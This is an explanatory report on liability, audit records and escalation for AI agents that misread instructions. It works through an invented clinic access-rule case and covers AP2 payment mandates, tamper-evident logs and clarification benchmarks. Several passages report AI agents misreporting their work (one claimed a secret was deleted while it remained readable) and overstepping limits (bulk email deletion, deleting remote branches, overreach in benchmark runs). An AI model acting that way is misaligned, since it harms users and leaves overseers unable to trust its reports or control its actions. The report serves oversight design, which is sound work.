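All the claims based on carelessness require proof of what a person or company did wrong, and the AI's independence can hide the wrongdoing. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an AI system called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches other programs, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user neither asked for the copying nor knew about it, the developer can say its system has many lawful uses, and nobody can sue the programs.

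Their proposal, "operational agency", asks courts to study how the AI system behaved and use the findings as evidence about the people behind it. It does not make the AI a legal person. Mukherjee and Chang look for stand-ins for the things that courts examine in human defendants:

- The goals that the system pursued stand in for intent.
- The outcomes that it predicted stand in for foresight.
- The safeguards that its makers included stand in for the care they took.

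A diagram then links these features to the developer, the deployer and the user, so that a court can divide the fault among them.

Suppose the clinic intermediary's saved output shows that it generated two readings of "looking after", one with cover shifts and one without, and selected the second because it matched an existing field. That would be good evidence that the ambiguity was detectable. If the provider had also built the intermediary to produce a rule every time, never a clarifying question, the failure would look like the result of a design decision. In failure A, investigators could see whether the product had any check for missing conditions.

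The evidence about safeguards is the most convincing of these, because people chose the safeguards and recorded those choices in design documents. Foresight is harder to prove, because a model may have predicted that a nurse would need access without anyone at the provider having thought about nurses. Cheong and colleagues also cite research showing that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Operational agency is a proposal for judges and legislators, so a claimant today would have to use this evidence to support an existing claim such as negligence.

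### What courts and legislatures have done

Few rulings concern a misread instruction to an AI system. The closest well-known one is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by a Canadian small-claims tribunal. Legislators have addressed AI liability more generally through California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and the EU AI Act. The table gives their status on 7 October 2026.

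| Source and status | Who pays | Who must prove what | Does it protect an individual approver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada*: ruling of February 2024, not binding on other courts | The company that deployed the chatbot | The customer proves a careless, misleading statement, reasonable reliance and a loss | The question did not arise |
| California AB 316: in force since 1 January 2026 | Whoever is liable under existing law | The claimant proves the usual elements of the claim; the defendant cannot use the AI's autonomy as a defence | No, although other defences remain |
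| Colorado's 2026 law: takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Developer and deployer, according to fault | The claimant proves a breach of existing discrimination law | Not specifically |
| EU Product Liability Directive: covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | The manufacturer, including a software maker | The injured person proves a defect, damage and a causal link, but courts can presume some of this | Largely, because claims go to businesses in the supply chain |
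| EU AI Act: main high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | The provider or deployer, through fines | The authority shows that the company breached its duties | Not expressly, but the deployer must equip the people who oversee the system |

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

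In this case, as in failure A, an AI system misstated an organisation's written policy. Air Canada could not escape liability by showing that the correct version was available elsewhere. But Moffatt was an outsider whom the system had misinformed. The tribunal did not have to decide whether the airline's instructions to the chatbot were clear, or whether the airline could recover the money from the chatbot's maker.

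AB 316 stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability on the ground that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault, so the clinic and the provider could continue to blame each other for failure B. AB 316 also doesn't specify who should be blamed instead of the AI, and some of the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study put part of the blame on the victim or the user.

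A new Colorado law addresses that division more directly. It replaces a 2024 AI act and covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. When such a system leads to unlawful discrimination, developers and deployers are each responsible according to their fault. This gives each company a reason to keep evidence of what it told the other. The law probably wouldn't cover the clinic's access rules, since refusing to open a record is not that kind of decision and neither failure involves discrimination.

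The European directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data files. A patient injured by a missed dose in failure B could therefore claim, but a patient whose file was open to every nurse in failure A could not claim for the loss of privacy alone. This is nearly the reverse of the moral position, because failure A is the clearer mistake.

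The injured patient would still have to show that the intermediary was defective. The provider could argue that "formally assigned" was a fair reading, and the patient could reply that a product for clinics should ask about cover. Cheong and colleagues see the directive as a useful model because it combines strict liability with presumptions that help people who lack technical information. For example, a court can presume a defect if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The clinic's own mistakes would not reduce what the provider owes the patient.

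The AI Act mainly regulates conduct and does not give victims a general right to compensation. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks and design for human oversight. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and keep certain logs. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. An intermediary that only writes access rules for a clinic may fall into neither group.

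For failure A in Europe, an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, may matter more than any of these. Under it, a company that handles personal data on another organisation's behalf can owe compensation if it acts outside or contrary to that organisation's lawful instructions. If the provider runs the intermediary and handles the clinic's patient data, its liability could depend on whether the rule followed the manager's sentence, which it plainly did not in failure A. In failure B, the provider could argue, much as Livingston's agents successfully did, that it stayed within the words it received.

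Courts may see few such disputes because the losses are often small, or because the contract between customer and provider settles who bears them. The lack of rulings makes it hard to predict how a judge would treat a permitted reading by an AI system. The outcome for Failure A is easier to predict, since hardly any legal theory would excuse a rule that ignores a plainly stated condition.

### The administrator who approved the rule

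Someone who approves a rule as part of their job is not usually immune from liability. Cheong and colleagues explain that under American law, agents remain personally liable to outsiders for their own torts, even when they act within their authority. The clinic's liability is additional, so the patient can sue either the clinic or the person who approved the rule. A patient would normally sue the clinic, which is more likely to have insurance and enough money to pay.

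An administrator facing a claim would want to show what was on his screen, because that bears on whether he could have spotted the missing condition. Where the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A clinic that gave him none of these would struggle to present his approval as a proper safeguard.

Criminal law can be harsher on the person nearest to the failure. Mukherjee and Chang cite the fatal Uber crash of 2018, a familiar example of a moral crumple zone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators had found that she was looking at her phone before the crash and that Uber had not adequately supervised its drivers.

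## Records and audits: tracing an action to what a person approved

An administrator who approved a faulty rule has a much better defence if someone kept a copy of what his screen showed. The manager, the clinic and the provider each depend on other evidence, and an organisation can easily keep some of it and lose the rest. To find where the guidance was misread, an investigator needs the manager's original text, the intermediary's restatement, the finished rule and its version, the approval, the permissions in force at the time, and each decision at the enforcement point.

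### Reconstructing failure A

The table gives an invented record for failure A, in which every nurse can read every record.

| Entry | What it contains | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance as given | The manager's sentence, including "patients they are looking after" | The manager appears to have asked for open access |
| Restatement | "Nurses can view patient records" | Nobody can tell whether the model lost the condition when it read the sentence or when it wrote the code |
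| Rule and version | Version 1, which has no condition about patients, and the name of the model that wrote it | If the clinic has since repaired the rule, the investigator finds a correct one and suspects the records system of ignoring it |
| Approval | The administrator's name, the time, and his screen, which showed code and a notice that it had compiled | The administrator appears to have accepted a fault he could see |
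| Permissions in force | Version 1, and no other rule about nurses | The intermediary gets the blame for a rule that somebody added by hand |
| Decisions | A nurse from another ward opened the patient's record, and version 1 allowed it | Nobody can prove who read the file or which rule let them in |

Suppose a patient complains that her neighbour, a nurse on another ward, has read her file. The investigator starts with the access decision and finds that version 1 of the rule allowed it. No other rule was in force, so the records system followed version 1. The rule's text matches what the administrator approved, so nobody altered it after approval. The manager's sentence includes the condition but the restatement does not, so the intermediary lost the condition while reading the sentence, before it wrote any code.

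Omitting the manager's sentence or a copy of the screen the approver saw is especially dangerous because the rest of the record still looks complete. If the manager's sentence is missing, the record begins with "Nurses can view patient records", every later entry is consistent with that, and she takes the blame for an instruction she never gave. A record that lacks the screen still contains the faulty rule and the name of the man who approved it. An investigator would probably call him careless, not knowing that he saw only code.

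The same record would be less helpful for failure B, in which the system locks out a nurse covering a shift. It would show that the intermediary turned "looking after" into "formally assigned", but not what the manager meant, because nobody had mentioned cover shifts when she wrote the sentence.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

Companies have gone furthest with this kind of record in online shopping. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases that an AI agent makes on someone's behalf. Google announced it in September 2025 and later contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for logging in securely. Ordinary card payment systems are designed for a customer who clicks "buy" on a website. Under AP2, the customer approves a mandate, which is a signed record of what the agent may buy or pay. Other companies then check the purchase against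 the mandate.

Version 0.2 has two kinds of mandate, and each can be open or closed.

| | Open: limits for the agent | Closed: one specific purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate, for the merchant | Acceptable items, quantities and merchants | A cart that the merchant has signed |
| Payment mandate, for the companies handling the money | Limits such as a maximum amount and a list of allowed payees | The exact amount, payee and card for that cart |

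Users who are present at the checkout approve the closed mandates directly. Users who want the agent to buy something later approve open mandates, and the agent signs the closed ones when it finds a match. Before the user leaves, the agent must restate the purchase request as it has interpreted it. The user must then approve this and prove their identity, for example with a fingerprint, on a "trusted surface", a screen that conventional software controls. AP2 bars language models from running that screen because it treats all of them as potential attackers.

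### One pair of shoes

AP2's documentation includes the data for a purchase of gold trainers but not the user's original request, which might have been, "Get me the gold SuperShoes in a 9 if they're no more than $200."

1. The shopping agent drafts an open checkout mandate for one pair from a shop called Demo Merchant, and an open payment mandate with a limit of $200. It repeats its understanding to the user.
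2. The trusted surface displays the mandates and the user approves them. They last for one hour and contain the agent's public key, so no other program can use them.
3. The agent fills a cart. The merchant signs a description of it: one pair, women's size 9, $199, with 30 days to return them.
4. Thirteen seconds after the start of the open mandates, the agent signs a closed payment mandate. It signs a closed checkout mandate six seconds later. Both contain a hash of the signed cart, a short code computed from its contents that would change if the cart did.
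5. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks that Demo Merchant is an allowed payee and that 19,900 cents is no more than 20,000. It then releases a payment token.
6. The merchant checks the cart against the checkout mandate, and its payment processor checks the payment mandate. Each returns a signed receipt.

If the user disputes the charge, an investigator can recompute the hash and check whether both mandates and both receipts belong to the same cart. This would show if the agent had spent $250 or bought a different model. Under AP2, the result can serve as evidence, but payment networks decide who bears the loss.

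Now suppose the shoes don't fit because the user meant a UK size 9 and the agent chose a US one. Every check would still pass. The open checkout mandate identifies the shoes like this:

```json
{
  "id": "supershoe_limited_edition_gold_sneaker_womens_9_0",
  "title": "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold"
}
```

The size is in the identifier but not in the title. If the trusted surface displayed only the title, the user would approve a size without seeing it. The title in the merchant's cart does include the size, but the user has left by then.

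AP2 does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. The agent drafts the limits, so a misreading can enter the mandate before anyone approves it. According to AP2's security guidance, the limits contain the damage even if an attacker manipulates the agent, but that protection depends on the limits being right. In another of AP2's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to convert into a limit, but "close" is harder. The standard checkout limits cover only merchants and items, so the agent would have to turn "close" into a list of acceptable tickets, much as the clinic's intermediary had to turn "looking after" into a database field.

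Even a price limit can be unclear. AP2 defines a payment limit as a whole number of cents, but its own example sets a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars.

Version 0.1 of AP2 allowed for better evidence, because the mandate for purchases in the user's absence could include a "prompt playback", a plain-language statement of how the agent understood the request. The mandate formats in version 0.2 list no such field, perhaps because AP2 aims to keep users' conversations with their agents private. The agent must still repeat its understanding to the user, but a company could follow the format without keeping a record of what the agent said. In the dispute over shoe sizes, the parties could therefore prove which shoes the user approved, but perhaps not what the user asked for or what the agent replied.

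### Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google introduced another record, called Verifiable Intent, in March 2026. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, describes it in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* as a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the agent's dealings with the merchant. According to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, AP2 sets out how companies create and share a user's authorisation, while Verifiable Intent sets out how they prove it to one another. A bank could check the proof itself instead of relying on the agent company's private logs, even for a purchase that did not use AP2.

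Fourez writes that the record captures the consumer's "specific instructions", which seems to mean the user's own request. Kaushik describes it more narrowly, as constraints, scope and rules for delegation, which an agent produces by interpreting the request. If the record holds only these, it would be no more help than AP2 is when the shoe size is wrong.

Mastercard has published the specification and some sample software. Fourez expects the record to make disputes quicker and fairer, but he reports no tests of that, and Mastercard is building Verifiable Intent into its own payment product.

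### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled the key approved this exact text and that nobody has changed it since. The person may still not have read the text, the screen may not have displayed it clearly, and the text may not have matched what they wanted. One of AP2's principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", but when the agent drafts the mandate, the signed text records the agent's inference about what the user intends.

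The signing key may not belong to the user. AP2 lets users sign with a credential from a separate issuer, but it also lets the company that provides the agent sign for them after getting their consent. In the shoe example, the provider signs the open mandates with its own key. This is simpler, but if the agent misreads the user, the company that provided it is also vouching for the user's approval.

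Signatures are much better at catching approval from the wrong person. In *Agents of Chaos*, Natalie twice approved resetting Chris's email account. If the agent had required a signature from Chris's key, her approval would have failed.

A signature could make matters worse for the clinic's administrator. If he had approved failure A's rule with a fingerprint, he could not deny approving it, and a board might take the fingerprint as proof that he had understood the rule. But he may have seen only code, or received so many requests that he had stopped reading them. A saved copy of the screen, with the time he spent on it, would be fairer evidence of what he could have noticed.

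### Logs that reveal tampering

A signature protects a document from alteration, but whoever stores the documents can still delete one. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) presents PunkGo, a program that records AI agents' actions on the user's own computer and makes later changes to the record detectable. It uses a Merkle tree, a structure that already protects public logs of website security certificates. The program hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes them again until only one is left, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root, so anyone who kept an earlier copy of the root can detect the change.

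The same structure makes it cheap to prove that an entry belongs to the log. The proof needs only enough hashes to climb from the entry to the root. For a log of 10,000 entries, that is

⌈log₂ 10,000⌉ = 14 hashes,

or 448 bytes at 32 bytes each.

Zhang tested the log by changing the third of five entries directly in the database. The altered entry no longer matched its stored hash, and the proof failed, as it should. Recording an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds on a desktop computer, too little for a user to notice. The current software handles long logs poorly, and Zhang found a test with 100,000 entries impractical. These are the developer's own tests, and an outsider's attempt to defeat the system would provide stronger evidence.

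In another test, PunkGo rejected five forbidden actions and recorded none of them. The clinic would need those records, because the harm in failure B begins with a refusal and would otherwise leave no trace in the log. AP2 handles this better, since a merchant that rejects a mandate must return a signed receipt with the reason.

Another weakness is that PunkGo records what an agent reports without checking that it happened. If an agent deleted ten files and reported deleting only one, the log would preserve the false report, although it would also prove which agent made it.

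The most serious problem is that the person who runs the computer could falsify the record. Zhang acknowledges that someone with full control of the machine could stop the program, rewrite the entries and build a new tree. Only an outsider holding an earlier root would notice, and PunkGo does not yet send roots to outsiders. At the clinic, the IT office probably has this control, and its administrator approved the faulty rule. The clinic could reduce the risk by sending each day's root to its auditor, who could detect later changes without seeing any patient data.

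### Binding an agent to a person

A log of an agent's actions is less useful if nobody knows whose agent it was. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that ties each agent to a responsible person or organisation. The owner passes a biometric check, such as a face scan, and registers the agent on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. When the agent deals with someone else, it supplies a mathematical proof that the registered program is running and that its owner has passed the check. An ordinary login key proves only that someone holds it, so an attacker who stole one could use it with different software.

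Lin and colleagues timed this on a computer with an Apple M1 chip. Each proof took 15 to 40 seconds to produce and less than a tenth of a second to check. Proving the owner's identity, the agent's configuration and three steps of work took about 2 minutes and 43 seconds in total. That delay might be acceptable for a rule the clinic will use for a year, but not for every request to open a record. They evaluated speed and blockchain fees, but not attempts to break the system.

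South and colleagues (2025) proposed a more conventional approach called authenticated delegation. As Lin and colleagues describe it, the proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "sign in with" buttons. Each agent gets a token containing a unique identifier, a list of its capabilities and details of the delegation. Lin and colleagues, who are promoting a rival system, object that the approach depends on central identity services, works poorly across organisations and does not prove which code is running. Some of these objections matter little to a clinic that already runs one login service for all its staff.

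| Question after failure A | PunkGo's log | Binding Agent ID | Authenticated delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the record? | Yes, it can tell, if an outsider kept an earlier root | For the steps with a proof | Not its purpose |
| Who is behind the agent? | The account that created it | A verified owner | The person who delegated to it |
| Was the registered program running? | No answer | Can prove it | No answer |
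| Does the rule match the manager's sentence? | No answer | No answer | No answer |

None of the three can settle the last question. Proof that the registered intermediary wrote "Nurses can view patient records" would confirm only that the mistake came from that intermediary.

Binding can also lead people to blame the wrong person. Lin and colleagues want every consequence to be "irrefutably traceable" to the agent's principal. In failure A, that trail would end with the clinic or its manager, who stated the condition clearly. The trail should also identify the provider, the model's version and the approver, because knowing who owns the agent doesn't show who made the error.

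### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

The quickest way to investigate failure A would be to ask the intermediary why it dropped the condition, but its answer alone would be poor evidence of the cause. The intermediary would probably give a sensible explanation, perhaps that the clinic's database had no list of each nurse's patients, which might or might not be true.

If a human clerk says, "I thought you meant assigned nurses," people usually treat this as a report of what the clerk was thinking. Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone (2026) argue in *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* that people can't make the same inference about AI agents, because an agent's behaviour is not reliable evidence of the inner states it would indicate in a person. They note that people are also unreliable when they explain their own behaviour. Their argument is conceptual rather than experimental,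 and they take no position on whether agents have inner states.

Agents have given false accounts of their own work. Ash, the agent in *Agents of Chaos*, claimed that a secret was gone while Chris could still read it on the email provider's website. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's example, a model wrote an email rule and gave a reason for it that described a narrower rule.

A better method is to rerun the translation with one thing changed. The investigator would need the original sentence, the same version of the model, and the list of database fields it had available. Models can give different results each time, so the test would need many runs. Suppose the model dropped the condition in 30 of 100 runs with the original database, but in only 2 of 100 after someone added a field linking nurses to patients. That would be good evidence that the missing field contributed to the error, whatever explanation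 the intermediary gave. The clinic could not run this test if the provider had withdrawn that version of the model.

The intermediary's original restatement is still worth keeping as evidence of what the intermediary told the manager or the administrator before the rule took effect, and therefore of what they had a chance to correct.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Zhang summarises the relevant parts of the EU AI Act. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically. Article 14 requires that people can oversee and interrupt such a system, and Article 19 sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs. The EU has postponed these duties since Zhang wrote, and they may not apply to the clinic's intermediary.

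Even a clinic that met these duties could lack the evidence it needs. A log of events might contain every decision to open a record but not the sentence the manager wrote or the screen the administrator saw. Six months is also short for rules that last for years. If the administrator approved the faulty rule in January and the nurse read her neighbour's file in September, a clinic that deleted each log after six months would still have the log of the access but not of the approval. It would do better to keep the approval while the rule is in force and for as long afterwards as anyone could bring a claim.

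Zhang also points out that the logging duties assume that a provider controls a central log. People who run agents on their own computers may have no such provider, so they would have to keep the records themselves.

### What an outside auditor can check

Software can do much of an auditor's work. With access to the clinic's records, an auditor could:

- recompute the hashes and compare them with an earlier root to find altered or missing entries
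- verify that the approver's key was valid and that the approver had authority over the rule
- compare the approved rule with the one in force
- run logged requests through the rule again and look for different answers
- log in as a nurse and try to open the record of a patient on another ward.

Only the last of these would reveal failure A, because the other checks compare the faulty rule with itself. The auditor also has to read some of the guidance beside the finished rules. Checking every rule may be too expensive, but a random sample can be informative. If a share p of the rules are mistranslations, and the auditor recognises every one in a sample of n, the chance of finding at least one is about

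1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5% of the rules are wrong, a sample of 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, the auditor needs a sample of 299 for the same chance. At five minutes each, 59 comparisons would take about five hours. The calculation assumes a large set of rules and does not account for how serious each error is. An auditor should therefore read every rule that opens sensitive records and sample the rest.

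Audits can also become a formality. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms for disaster response, warns that organisations often turn broad principles such as human control into logs, checklists and formal sign-offs. These may support people's judgement, or "merely demonstrate control on paper". A clinic, for example, could have a signed approval for every rule even though nobody had read the rules.

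Timestamps would help an auditor spot approvals given without careful review. If an administrator approved 200 rules in an hour, he spent an average of 18 seconds on each. If he also never rejected one, the auditor should doubt the approvals.

### Privacy, cost and control

A record detailed enough to locate a misreading is also sensitive. The clinic's guidance might mention a patient by name, and a log of who opened which records on a cancer ward reveals who has cancer. Zhang acknowledges a conflict between logs that nobody can alter and the right to erasure under data protection law. One possible solution is to encrypt each person's entries with a separate key and destroy the key when that person's data must be erased. The hashes would still match the encrypted text, so the log would still pass its checks, but the clinic would lose the evidence along with the data. PunkGo does not yet do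 this.

AP2 and Verifiable Intent instead limit what each company sees. In the shoe purchase, the merchant needs the checkout mandate and the wallet needs the payment mandate. The merchant would not normally learn that the user was willing to pay $200. Knowing this might tempt it to raise the price by a dollar. The protection is weaker if the merchant processes its own payments, as AP2 allows. In a dispute, an investigator can use the cart's hash to link the two mandates.

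Storing records costs little compared with making sense of them. OpenAI's expensive search for incidents like the Medicare breach is an example. An organisation that links each action to a rule and an approval from the start should have much less to search, although it must pay for that work even if nothing goes wrong.

The hardest objection concerns who controls the logs. Amazon holds whatever record exists of Kiro's session before the December outage, and outsiders cannot check its account. Under AP2, more parties hold the evidence. The merchant can supply the checkout mandate, the credential provider, card network and payment processor can supply the payment mandate, and the shopping agent can supply both. A company that altered its own copy would therefore risk contradiction. But AP2 does not list the user as a source, so a shopper may have to ask the companies involved for evidence against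 one of them.

Zhang argues that people have a right to a complete record of what AI agents do on their own hardware. That right would help the shopper if the agent ran on her laptop, but not the patient whose neighbour read her file, because the clinic owns the hardware. She would have to ask the clinic for the log, which would be evidence against the clinic.

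## Escalation: when the intermediary should ask, and whether asking works

A well-timed question can prevent a misreading that records would help explain only after it had done harm. An intermediary might ask the clinic's manager a clarifying question, such as "Does 'looking after' include nurses covering a shift?", or send the administrator an approval request, such as "Enforce this rule?" The manager can answer from what she already knows, but the administrator has to find the fault in the rule himself before he can object.

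### Four reasons to stop

Proposals for escalation mostly rely on four triggers:

- The guidance has several plausible readings. In an incident from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent issued a command to delete the copies on a remote server. The user may have meant only the local ones.
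- The action is irreversible or costly, such as deleting data or making a payment.
- Two instructions conflict. If the clinic's privacy policy bars temporary staff from patient records, it conflicts with the manager's sentence whenever a temporary nurse looks after a patient.
- A series of permitted steps drifts away from what anyone authorised. The clinic might extend the nurses' rule to students, then to agency staff, then to the receptionists who book their shifts, with a good reason each time.

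Software can look for ambiguity by translating the guidance several times and checking whether the results differ. ClarifyGPT, a method that *CONTRA* (2026) uses as a comparison, generates several programs from one request, runs them on the same inputs and bases its questions on differences in their behaviour. At the clinic, ten drafts of the rule might treat a nurse on cover differently, and the intermediary could then ask about that case. But if the intermediary translated "looking after" as "formally assigned" in all ten, it would find no difference to ask about.

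Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that the principal should set escalation conditions before the agent starts. They imagine an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. Checking every message would defeat the purpose, and reviewing overall patterns would be too coarse to protect what the principal cares about. Instead, the principal writes down rules, values and conditions for stopping, lets the secretary work, then inspects the results and revises the instructions. This helps, but an AI can also misread an escalation condition such as "ask me about anything sensitive".

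The agent can also lose the condition. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a researcher who told an email agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. The agent's memory system dropped the instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. An enforcement point that blocked any deletion she had not approved would not have depended on the agent's memory.

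### When a question pays for itself

A question takes up the reviewer's time and delays the work, so it has to prevent enough harm to justify the cost. Let

- p be the chance that the intermediary has misread the guidance
- H be the harm if the misreading takes effect
- d be the catch rate, the chance that the reviewer notices the misreading and corrects it
- c be the cost of asking.

Asking pays when

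p × H × d > c.

Suppose an intermediary has a 5% chance of misreading its guidance, a misreading would do $2,000 of harm, and asking a reviewer costs $5. The expected harm is $100, and asking reduces it by the share of misreadings that the reviewer catches. Asking is therefore worth its cost only if reviewers catch more than 5% of misreadings.

The catch rate depends heavily on what the intermediary asks. If it asks the manager directly whether nurses on cover count, she will almost certainly know, so d is close to 1. The $5 question is then worth asking whenever the chance of a misreading is above 0.25%. A request to approve a page of code might catch so few misreadings that it is not worth sending.

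H should include harm to everyone, because the clinic bears the burden of asking but the patient may suffer most from a mistake. Counting only the clinic's losses would lead to too few questions. The hardest number to estimate is p, because an intermediary may have no sign that it has misread a sentence.

### How frequent questions lower the catch rate

People tend to stop reading requests that are nearly always harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. Claude Code normally shows a permission prompt before it runs a command. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

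Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, the $5 question in the example would prevent $17 of harm early in the session but only $5, the cost of asking, after 50 or more prompts.

The figures may not carry over to the clinic. The testers had no project to lose, so they may have been less careful than an administrator would be with patient records. But the command was obviously dangerous, and a missing condition is much harder to spot. People who click quickly may also reach 50 prompts sooner, which could explain some of the decline. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used it to justify replacing most prompts.

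If fatigue causes the decline, each question makes the others less effective. Suppose an intermediary makes 100 decisions a week. Twenty are doubtful, each with a 20% chance of a misreading, and the other 80 each have a 1.25% chance. Suppose also the reviewer catches 5% of misreadings when the intermediary asks about everything, and 17% when it asks only about the doubtful decisions.

| | Ask about all 100 | Ask about the 20 doubtful ones |
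|---|---|---|
| Expected misreadings among them | 5 | 4 |
| Catch rate | 5% | 17% |
| Misreadings caught | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Harm prevented, at $2,000 each | $500 | $1,360 |
| Cost, at $5 a question | $500 | $100 |
| Net benefit | $0 | $1,260 |

The reviewer catches more misreadings by answering a fifth as many questions.

The basic rule needs an extra term to include this effect. Let S be the expected number of misreadings among the questions that the reviewer already has to answer, and suppose one more question lowers the catch rate from d to d′. The extra question pays only when

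H × [d′p − (d − d′)S] > c.

The expected number of misreadings among the 20 doubtful decisions, S, is 4. If another question has a 5% chance of concerning a misreading and lowers the catch rate from 17% to 16.8%, asking it would prevent $16.80 of expected harm but let through another $16 on the other questions. The net benefit would be 80 cents, less than the $5 the question costs.

### Whether agents notice an unclear request

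*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when an instruction leaves out something important. Its 69 tasks were routine software operations, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service. Each task had 32 wordings, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect shared systems. The correct action was the same for every wording of a task, and software checked what the agent had changed.

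The agents worked without any permission prompts, so only their own judgement could make them stop. The table gives percentages of all runs. In most of the remaining runs, the agent refused, stopped after producing a plan, or failed to finish.

| Agent and model | Asked a question | Did only the right thing | Changed the wrong thing or too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 38.3 | 19.8 | 27.9 |
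| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 44.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5 | 25.3 | 32.2 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8 | 15.5 | 32.6 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7 | 36.8 | 46.3 |

When the agents did act, they overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the set-up. The main cause was an unclear target. When the instruction named one exact object, 67.9% of the agents' actions were right and went no further than necessary. With the vaguest instructions, which could match several objects, the figure fell to 8.6%.

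Agents asked more questions as the target became less clear, but the stakes made little difference. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would spread to shared systems. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, while danger alone does not show it what information it lacks. Deployers should therefore build a stop before risky actions into the enforcement point rather than rely on the agent to stop itself.

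Asking more often did not always reduce overstepping. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in one program as in the other but overstepped at almost the same rate in both. The test classified the agent's final message, so it cannot show whether the agent would have acted correctly once its question was answered. The models tested were also smaller than the most capable ones now available, and the rates may already be out of date.

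The clinic's intermediary might have more trouble noticing that its instruction is ambiguous. In these tasks, an agent could often see several branches or services that matched the instruction, but the clinic's database may have only one field connecting nurses to patients.

An agent could score well on a test of asking by asking about everything, so some benchmarks also penalise needless questions. *CLEAT* (2026) presents a training method and tests it on a mix of vague and complete instructions. The trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. Other methods with similar asking rates differed a good deal in how often they decided correctly.

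*CONTRA* uses a benchmark of 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones. An agent may ask up to five questions, and each earns credit only if it matches one the benchmark lists as useful. Questions about complete tasks count against the agent. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of eleven coding agents, similarly rewards finding missing requirements and penalises repetitive questions. This scoring discourages unnecessary questions, but it can undervalue a good question that the benchmark's designers overlooked.

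*SWE-Clar* (2026) goes further by testing the finished software as well as the questions. It gives 100 projects with incomplete requirements to nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, while another model plays the client. Scoring the questions and the software separately would show when an agent asks about everything that matters but still builds the wrong thing. However, a simulated client does not get tired of questions the way a clinic manager would.

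### What users do with permission prompts

Data from deployed systems fills part of that gap. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Anthropic's models. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions that figure had passed 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between user messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, though experienced users may also give the agent harder work that needs more correction. Interruption is a poor substitute for approval when the first mistake is irreversible. For example, once a nurse has read her neighbour's file, the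 clinic can close her access but cannot undo the disclosure.

The agent also stopped by itself, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It offered a choice of approaches in 35% of these stops, asked about a vague or incomplete request in only 13%, and sought approval in 11%. The study doesn't establish whether the agent asked at the right moments. Claude itself classified the interactions, and most of these findings concern software work.

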